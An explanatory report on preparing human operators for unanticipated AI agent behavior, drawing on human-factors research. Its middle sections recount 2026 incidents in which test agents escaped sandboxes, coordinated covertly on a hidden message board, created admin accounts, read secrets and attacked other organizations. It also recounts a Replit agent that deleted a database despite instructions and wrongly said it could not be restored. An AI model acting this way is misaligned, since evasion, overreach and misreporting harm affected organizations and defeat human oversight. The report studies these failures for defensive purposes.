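# Preparing human operators for AI behaviors no written procedure anticipated

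## What counts as AI behavior that no procedure covers, and who has to respond?

People who run AI systems work mostly from written procedures, but AI systems sometimes do things those procedures do not cover. Training operators for such behavior is new, but nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and computer security teams have prepared staff for unfamiliar emergencies for decades. Most of the controlled evidence on this kind of training comes from those fields, and nobody appears to have published a controlled trial with people who run AI systems.

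In a hypothetical case, a software company has an AI model repairing failing tests overnight. An unrelated alert wakes the on-call engineer, and while reading the logs she notices that the model has also copied a folder of configuration files to another server and scheduled a job to refresh the copy every hour. The tests now pass, no customer has complained, and the copy may be a sensible backup, but nobody asked for it. Her team has written instructions for outages, runaway bills and leaked passwords, but none that cover what the model did.

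The engineer is the *operator*, a person who is responsible for running or watching an AI system and can intervene. A researcher in charge of a test would also be an operator. The model is an *agent* because it has tools and can take a series of actions by itself. The team's instructions are *runbooks*, written steps for handling a known kind of problem. The hourly copy is *unanticipated behavior* because no runbook covers it, or at least she cannot match one to it.

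She has several options, including waiting until morning. She can *halt* the agent by pausing it, cutting its access to the servers or terminating it. She can *preserve state* by saving the records and the running condition that someone will need later to find out what happened. She can also *report* the behavior to someone with wider knowledge or authority, inside or outside the company.

### Working without a rule

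Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, gave the most widely used account of her position. He had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits (*From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he divided skilled work into three levels, according to how a person controls it.

Skill-based behavior runs without conscious attention, as when someone rides a bicycle or types a familiar command. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or something like a recipe. A runbook is a collection of such rules. Knowledge-based behavior begins when no rule fits. The person then has to spell out the goal, think of possible plans and test each one, either by trying it or by predicting its effects from a mental model of the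 system.

That last kind of work is slow because people can hold only a few parts of a problem in mind at once, so they have to follow a web of causes one link at a time. Rasmussen added that people prefer chains of simple steps and seldom go back to try another line of thought, so their reasoning can also be poor.

Rasmussen's example is a flow meter on a pipe. An operator may track the needle and adjust a valve to hold it at a set point. Or the operator may treat a reading as a cue for a standard act, such as recalibrating the meter if it shows flow when the valve is shut. If the reading is still wrong after that, no standard act remains, so the operator has to think about what could be happening in the pipes and may suspect a leak. The operator uses the needle differently in each case even though it looks the same, and Rasmussen thought that people find this change hard.

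He supported the point with testimony from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure, so he took a high reading to mean too much coolant when the plant was losing coolant. Another said that no procedure for the event existed, yet "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by."

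Two men's recollections of one accident cannot establish a general law, and Rasmussen offered his levels as a qualitative scheme. He based it partly on transcripts of maintenance technicians and plant operators describing their reasoning. He conceded that experiments on knowledge-based behavior, and on how overlearned routines interfere with it, are very difficult. The scheme is best read as a description of the task an operator faces, and it doesn't measure how much worse people perform.

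### Unimagined, unwritten or unrecognized

An operator can end up without a procedure in three ways. The event may be *unimagined* if, for example, nobody at the company had considered that an agent repairing tests might start copying files elsewhere. The procedure may be *unwritten* if a security engineer raised the possibility months ago and everyone agreed that it mattered, but the runbook is still waiting to be written. Or the event may be *unrecognized*. Suppose the company has a runbook for persistence mechanisms, which are anything that lets an intruder keep a foothold after losing access. A job that keeps refreshing a copy on a second server might well qualify, but the operator thinks it is a backup and never opens the runbook.

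Many procedures for handling AI behavior have probably not been written yet. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve the security of AI systems. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents came third in their ranking by cost-effectiveness, which suggests that these experts think much of this guidance still has to be written. The ranking does not show how many companies lack a playbook. Several of the paper's authors also disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services.

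Each gap has its own remedy. If the procedure is merely unwritten, someone can write it in an afternoon. Unrecognized events call for clearer alarms and practice in telling similar situations apart. Only unimagined events depend entirely on what the operator can work out on the spot. But all three feel alike to the person on shift. The Three Mile Island crew could not tell whether they had failed to find the right procedure or there was none, and the engineer with her hourly copy cannot tell either. Training will not help her much if it works only after she has identified which gap she is in.

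### The practice that automation takes away

Good automation leaves people less ready for situations no procedure covers. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate." In practice, the operator watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. These situations are unusual by definition, so handling them takes more skill than ordinary operation did.

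Meanwhile, manual skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves is also hard to recall if a person rarely needs it, and Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Such knowledge grows only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also lose short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm, like the engineer at two in the morning, has to act on minimal information.

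Monitoring is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organization METR, told Congress that leading AI developers already rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because the volume of data is so large (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

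People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and considers more factors than they can. Bainbridge thought the most an operator could do was judge whether the decisions looked acceptable. She wrote that written procedures "cannot cover all the possibilities," so employers count on operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then depend on their intelligence. The most reliable systems, where people rarely intervene, may therefore need the most spending on training.

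Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument about process industries, with examples from flight decks, and she ran no experiment for it. A review some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extended the argument to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve. A longer runbook, for instance, might encourage an operator to keep searching it. That is a reasonable worry for people who operate AI systems too, though nobody seems to have tested it on them.

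### How agents differ from ordinary software

Rasmussen defined his levels by how people represent the regularities of a "deterministic environment or system," one that does the same thing under the same conditions. An engineer trying to understand a pump can rely on that regularity, but she can rely on it less with an AI agent, partly because the agent can behave differently when given the same input.

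In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft contrasts this with ordinary security work, where responders replay what happened, trace it to a defect, patch it and confirm that the fault no longer appears. A model may give a harmful answer today and a different one to the same prompt tomorrow. Investigators may narrow the cause down to some mix of training data, later tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents without finding a single defect. Ordinary software also has faults that are hard to reproduce, especially timing faults, so the difference is partly one of degree. Still, the engineer learns very little if she reruns the job and no copy appears.

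Speed is another difference. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. The company gives no measurements, and its example concerns systems that produce content. The concern is at least as serious for an agent with access to servers, since each step can change something and the log may grow faster than the engineer can read it.

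Companies also run many agents at once, sometimes with one program assigning tasks to several of them. If she pauses the agent she can see, others may keep running, and one of them might recreate the job she just deleted.

The engineer can also ask the agent why it made the copy, but its fluent answer may be false. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by two staff members of the US standards agency NIST (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), lists hallucination, the confident production of false statements, among the ways AI malfunctions, and there is no reason to exempt statements about an agent's own actions. Unlike a faulty gauge, an agent can also make up a reason for its output. Rasmussen observed that people predict one another from presumed intentions and motives, with hardly any thought for inner mechanism, and that they were increasingly doing the same with complex information systems. People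 naturally do this with an agent that answers in sentences, but logs that the agent could not alter are better evidence than its explanation.

### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on events of this sort. That summer, several AI companies had disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and they add that it may also suit those that deploy such agents. In its press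 release, however, the NSA (2026) urged every organization that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

The agencies write "super intelligence," or "SI," where most people would write AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change on September 29, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that SI under the order means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. An "SI agent" in the guidance is therefore an AI agent in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" in use on government websites.

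The central term is *control incident*, an event in which "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organization. A *near miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so." The agencies distinguish both from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The action need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might move money or operate machinery without authorization.

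"Uninstructed" here excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection, where someone hides commands in text that the agent reads. The engineer therefore cannot tell whether she has a control incident until she knows the cause. If the copy broke no limit and threatened none, it is not even a near miss. A company can also foresee a particular control incident and write a runbook for it, and the agencies recommend a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios. Unanticipated behavior and control incidents overlap but are not the same, and an operator may have to act well before anyone can classify what she saw.

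Who should take over from her is less settled. Microsoft advises putting one person clearly in command, who can draw on specialists and need not be the deepest expert. Responsibility is even less clear between organizations. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, and for now the first response falls to whoever is watching.

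NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organizations to run drills and simulations for control incidents. In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through how they would respond as a fictional incident unfolds. In a *simulated anomaly drill*, they respond to a staged fault using their real tools or a simulator. A *rule of thumb*, such as Microsoft's "containment before investigation," is a short decision rule that an operator can use from memory before anyone knows the cause.

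## What did staff do when AI systems surprised them?

In July 2026, in the best documented of the summer's incidents, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

Most of what the public knows about what the staff did comes from their employer, OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report with a dated list of events in August. The main outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered the agents' actions, mostly between July 7 and 13. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

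### Two sightings before the outage

OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. But the sandboxes were all connected to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving notes for one another on that server, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

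Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say in its report which team, or whether anyone stopped the run or saved its records. According to WIRED, the news apparently never reached the leaders responsible for safety and security, and a company spokesperson did not explain why.

The team could hardly have foreseen an attack on another company, but it could see that agents were communicating when they should have been separate, and that some were online when they should have been offline. The team did not need to know the cause to report this. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training models. On June 11 it started training a new "highly persistent" model that could read messages left by earlier models, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI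 gave at a security conference.

The second sighting came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

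OpenAI has not given the responders' reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is supposed to produce hacking, so signs of hacking looked like the test working as intended. If so, the responders resembled the Three Mile Island operator who interpreted his gauge to fit the procedure he had in mind. They had correctly identified where the activity came from, which may have made it easy to skip asking whether the agents were still within their limits.

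Staff could have learned more that day. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the evening before. Checking the account list might have revealed them, and the server was a sensible place to look because agents were using it to move through the network. Instead, the agents could use the server for another week.

### A repair and a restart

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and WIRED noted that the company never explained the delay. July 4 was a Saturday and a public holiday, which may partly account for the delay.

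This time the responders found an account that nobody had authorized, along with unfamiliar add-ons and settings, and concluded that the agents had gained administrator control. The same day, they took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Within about a day, they had also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. By July 6 they had a rebuilt server running with the known weak points blocked.

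The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes this as a side effect, but according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the messages. But the saved storage probably still held a copy, so staff may have had the agents' conversations without knowing they should read them. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." Yet OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation.

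Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, believing it had fixed the problem. This was probably the most damaging decision of the summer. Staff had repaired a software fault, but one of the models they put back to work had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were accessible. An agent was on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and there was a new message board by that afternoon.

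Staff patched a flaw and resumed work, as is usual in security. But they knew by July 7 that their agents had taken over a server. Even without knowing about Hugging Face, they had reason to worry that the agents might find another way through.

### Five days without an alert

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them joined the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from July 11 to 13.

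There is no sign that any OpenAI employee noticed the attack while it was happening. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not using it on these tests. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. METR could not determine why so many stopped at once, and nothing suggests that anyone halted them because of the attack.

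OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company had already tuned its monitors to recognize the kinds of behavior its investigation uncovered, and they may still miss a different kind in a future incident.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had already gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. (Willison dates this contact to July 16.)

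The key alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19 (about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco), flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI has not said how responders spent those hours, though they must have spent some of them investigating. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also came on weekends, when the people who knew the tests best may well have been off duty.

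In the early hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They had also preserved files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so the responders asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its evidence.

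OpenAI discovered its role because staff saved some files and reported what was in them before they understood what it meant. If they had deleted the files, the two companies might have taken longer to realize they were investigating the same event. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

OpenAI took longer to halt everything. It reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by July 23 and stopped training and running the main model on July 25. It then found one more version from the same family and shut that down on July 29.

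### How much of this is hindsight?

Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and used "should" instead of "could" in a shorter account published the same day.

Such judgments are easier to make once the outcome is known. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more predictable than those who weren't, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone reading OpenAI's timeline today also knows the outcome and can be influenced in the same way.

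Judging the May team fairly would require knowing how many similar oddities led to nothing serious. OpenAI has not published that count, but it has released some clues. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind rose sharply. It also found that most cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Staff were therefore probably used to seeing agents leave notes where they shouldn't, and most of those notes presumably led to nothing serious.

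Other published figures do not show what share of odd-looking runs turned out to be serious, because they leave out the false alarms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

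The difficulty of foreseeing harm excuses some of the staff's decisions more than others. If only one strange note in a thousand leads to harm, halting a training run for each one would be very expensive, so it is hard to fault the May team for letting the run continue. Failing to report the note is harder to excuse, because a report takes only a few minutes. The restart on July 7 is even harder to defend, because by then staff had direct evidence that agents had taken over a server.

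### How other organizations noticed

Anthropic described its own cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described another in its *Incident Report*. OpenAI had a second case, in which its agents took over a little-used German wiki for programmers.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
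|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Automatic alert on July 19, then Hugging Face's reply on July 20 | About a week |
| OpenAI, German wiki | About two months, ending in summer | A volunteer moderator saw "spam" on June 2 | Unknown for OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic | Earliest incidents in April | Review of old test records, begun July 23 | About three months for the earliest |
| AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | Automatic alert on July 28 | Up to three days |

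Anthropic took longest to notice. For three months, nobody was watching its tests closely enough to be surprised, so its operators faced no decision. Staff moved quickly once OpenAI's announcement prompted them to review the tests. When they found records suggesting that a model might have reached the internet, they stopped all cybersecurity tests that same day, before they had confirmed any break-in. They identified all three incidents the next day, a Friday, and notified the affected organizations on Monday. The two they managed to reach had noticed nothing.

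The AI Security Institute responded fastest. Its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test were reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute later found that agents had gone beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Luck played a part, since the alert was general and an agent that avoided Tor might not have triggered it. OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had also given the institute's staff a recent example of what they might be looking at.

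Meta disclosed a case in the week after Anthropic did. According to Cybersecurity Docket's newsletter item *Meta*, the company said that a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then hacked another company. Anthropic's incidents also involved Irregular and unintended internet access. How or when Meta's staff noticed is less clear.

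Sometimes the first person to notice is outside the company. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator of a German wiki spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, apparently taking them for ordinary spam. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who uncovered the case inferred that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down.

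Reuters broke the story in September, and unnamed employees told it that they had known for weeks. If they are right, the staff halted the agents but the public heard nothing until the Reuters report. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed relevant incidents and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The European Commission confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

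In an Anthropic test that spring, researchers told a model to try to escape from its sandbox, and the person in charge learned that it had succeeded when the model sent an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). But an earlier case shows that operators cannot count on an agent to report on itself.

### When the agent describes its own damage

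In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent said the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function himself, and it worked.

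The story comes mainly from Lemkin's posts, which included screenshots of the exchange. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

Lemkin was a customer working largely alone, so he had no security team to alert him and no colleague to take over. He noticed the damage quickly because it was his own project. Deciding what to do next was harder, because the only apparent expert on the system had wrongly told him that nothing could be done. If he had believed this and started rebuilding from scratch, he might have lost data that was still recoverable. OpenAI's responders had a different problem, since their agents had left a large store of messages that nobody senior knew about.

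### Did odd events come to seem normal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle lost in January 1986. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, starting in 1981. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan argued that these people were mostly following the rules, and that their shared idea of what was normal had shifted a little with each decision.

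OpenAI's story looks similar at first, with odd behavior in May, June and early July and no disaster until mid-July. The June 27 decision fits best, because staff saw the behavior, explained it and let it continue. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to patch. People who see agents cheat every week without terrible consequences could easily become less alarmed by it.

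But Vaughan's explanation requires the same group to see the signal repeatedly and grow more tolerant of it. As far as outsiders can tell, one team saw the board in May, on-call responders found it in June, and the leaders handling the July outage had never heard of it, so they could not have grown used to it. When the July responders found an unauthorized administrator account, they took the server offline the same day, which suggests they had not grown complacent about intrusions.

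The simpler explanations cover more of the timeline:

- *No alert.* This accounts for July 8 to 13 at OpenAI and for Anthropic's three months. It cannot explain June 27, when the alert worked and responders investigated it.
- *No reporting route.* This is the likeliest reason that the May sighting went nowhere. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it admits that the behavior did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. A team that saw agents swapping notes may not have thought of it as an incident at all.
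- *No owner.* On June 27 the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, and it is unclear who had the authority to decide. Ownership may become harder to settle as companies automate more work. John Flynn, who leads security and privacy at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that it can become blurry whom in an organization an agent is working for.

Vaughan's book allows for such causes. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how an organization's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. This term describes the gap between the June responders and the July leaders better than normalization does.

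The AI Security Institute's case comes closer to her main idea. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Unlike NASA's standard, which had drifted, the institute's stayed the same while the models changed.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If staff have stopped being surprised, more alerts will mostly give them more to explain away, whereas a clear reporting route and a named decision-maker could help a great deal if the right person was never told. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the responders' notes from June 27 and a count of the earlier alerts they had dismissed. On the present evidence, missing alerts and poor communication explain most of what happened, and normalization may explain one decision.

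### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now aims for its monitoring software to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second target changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27, the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to continue after a severe alert. The rule doesn't settle the harder question of how strong the evidence should be before an operator halts a system.

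If each step took its full 30 minutes, staff would pause the agents about an hour after the first sign. On July 19 they took more than five and a half hours, counting only from the alert, and the agents read the stored secrets about two hours and forty minutes in. Meeting the targets might have prevented that loss if the alert had counted as severe.

The company is also adding to its response plan a procedure for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended. The procedure will list what staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which the team saw in May. It will also name the teams that must respond and specify who may pause a system, isolate it or approve a restart. Such a rule would have made someone clearly responsible for the July 7 decision.

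OpenAI is still building other parts, including tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. These would have helped in late July, when staff took days to find all the versions of the model. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, but it has not said how long that system would wait. Eventually, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

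OpenAI has not published figures on how often staff meet either target. The first target also depends on software that reads the models' reasoning, and Nolan reported that in OpenAI's tests, the reasoning of Astra, its next major model, revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior. The plan includes regular automated tests of the company's technical controls but mentions no drills for the people who will have 30 minutes to decide.

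## Why does ordinary training fail in unfamiliar events, and what kind carries over?

Practice would presumably help staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether to pause a system. But emergency training usually has people repeat the right response to a known fault until they can do it reliably, and many of them struggle when the fault later appears in an unfamiliar form.

*Transfer* means applying what someone learned in training to a different situation. People who run AI systems need a great deal of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Operators therefore can't rehearse them all, and the event they eventually face will differ from what they practiced. The value of their practice depends on how much of it still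 applies.

### What surprise does

In 2017, Annemarie Landman and her colleagues published a model of how pilots handle unexpected events. Its central idea is the *frame*, a person's working understanding of a situation. People use a frame to decide where to look, what a reading means and what to do next. They hardly notice their frame as long as events fit it.

Surprise begins when something doesn't fit a person's frame, their explanation of what is happening. The hypothetical engineer woken at night thinks an agent is repairing tests, but that doesn't explain the hourly copy. She can stretch the frame by deciding that the copy is a backup. If that doesn't work, she has to *reframe*, or find a new explanation that covers both the old facts and the new one. This is slow work of the kind Rasmussen called knowledge-based.

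Stress interferes with this kind of work. It narrows attention, and a person keeps trying to confirm the wrong frame instead of seeking other information, according to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*. The engineer might reread the test logs, because she is thinking about tests, and never look at what else is running on the second server. If she finds no explanation that works, the events may stop making sense to her, which adds to the stress and makes the next attempt harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues write in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a short article about their research, that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to react by reflex instead of analyzing the situation.

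*Startle* differs from surprise, though people in aviation often use the two words interchangeably. It is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden and intense stimulus, such as a loud bang. In its report on the 2017 model, the news service Inside Science gave the example of pilots in a storm, who may be startled by lightning but not surprised by it. An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can cause both reactions. A fault that develops slowly and poses no immediate threat can cause surprise without startle.

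A startled pilot can make a fatal mistake. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites the Colgan Air crash of 2009, in which the pilot responded to a stall by pulling back on the controls, the opposite of what a stall requires. But pilots mention surprise far more often than startle, by 4,361 reports to 583 in a search of incident reports that the review describes. The ratio is rough because pilots may not use these words as psychologists do.

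Strong startle also seems to slow thinking for a while. In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who startled more severely reacted more slowly in a second task that used sounds. The link disappeared when the researchers compared whole scenarios, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload and amount of manual flying.

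Startle probably matters less to people who run AI systems. A pager may make an engineer jump at two in the morning, but she has no control column to pull, and losing a few seconds usually does little harm. Her surprise, however, may last for hours. The model also shows that a loose enough frame is dangerous because it can fit almost anything. If OpenAI's responders let the test continue on June 27 because they expected a hacking test to produce hacking, they were never surprised and had no reason to look for another explanation.

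Landman's group built the model from earlier research on surprise, startle and decision-making, then illustrated it with real flight incidents. The model fits those incidents well, but that fit is not a test of the model because the researchers chose the incidents as illustrations.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how far pilots' emergency training carries over. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies that matched their training. All 18 responded correctly every time, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the 2013 study. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances not typical of training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical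 errors.

The comparison is persuasive because the same people faced the same emergencies both times. They had just shown that they knew the correct responses, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain their errors. More likely, they had trouble recognizing which emergency they were in. Geven argued that standard drills skip this step and never show pilots the many forms an emergency can take. "People don't just have these recognition skills," he said. Casner added that people in a drill tend to know "exactly what's coming and when." They therefore practice carrying out the response but not deciding that it is needed.

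The size of the drop is hard to judge from the press release, which gives no number for "frequently." The study showed a weakness in predictable drills, but it had no second group with a different kind of training, so Casner's advice to vary the drills was a sensible guess.

An AI company could easily build the same weakness into its own training. Suppose that in every quarterly rehearsal, an agent exceeds the same spending limit in the same way. After a year or so, the staff would respond perfectly to that event, but their managers would have learned very little about how the staff would handle anything else.

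### Crews who reasoned past their procedures

A study of nuclear plant crews is more encouraging. American nuclear crews must follow very detailed emergency procedures step by step, and Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) wanted to know how much thinking was still left to them. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* examines how crews dealt with events that the procedures did not fully cover. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part. Most crews had four or five members and faced two simulated emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyze.

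In one emergency, coolant leaked from the high-pressure reactor system into a low-pressure cooling system, which eventually broke. The first alarms were misleading because a relief valve sent some of the fluid to a tank inside the reactor's containment building. The tank ruptured, and the radiation there suggested an ordinary leak inside the building. At one plant, crews eventually reached a step that read "try and identify and isolate the leakage," with no further guidance. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but crews who followed the rules for moving between procedures could not always reach it.

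In the other emergency, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. While the crews tried to restore it, a relief valve began to leak, although its indicator showed it as closed. Pressure fell, but the crews' own efforts were also cooling the reactor, which could explain the early signs. The event involved surprise without startle, because there was no loud noise and the readings drifted slowly away from what the known causes could explain.

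Most crews coped by consulting piping diagrams and alarm printouts, working out where fluid might be escaping, and trying to isolate the leaks while continuing through the procedures. At the second plant, crews that had restored the water supply had to return to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most recognized that those steps no longer applied. In each scenario, however, at least one crew, or roughly 10 percent, had trouble finding the source of the problem and acting on it.

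Crews had more difficulty when the procedure left a choice to them. At the first plant, a note warned that they might have to start emergency coolant injection by hand if conditions "degrade." Starting it would have helped with the leak but could have delayed recovering the water supply. Most crews did not recognize that the decision was theirs, and few showed any sign of weighing the tradeoff. Most let conditions get worse until a threshold with more explicit instructions was reached.

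These people could trace a hidden leak through several connected systems, but many of them waited for a rule when the written text let them use their own judgment. Staff could wait in the same way if a policy only permits them to pause an agent.

Roth and colleagues did not compare different kinds of training, so their results cannot show which part of the crews' preparation helped. They also judged the crews' reasoning by what people said on videotape, so they counted a clue as missed if nobody mentioned it. A few crews included people who knew the scenario in advance, although instructors told those people to stay passive.

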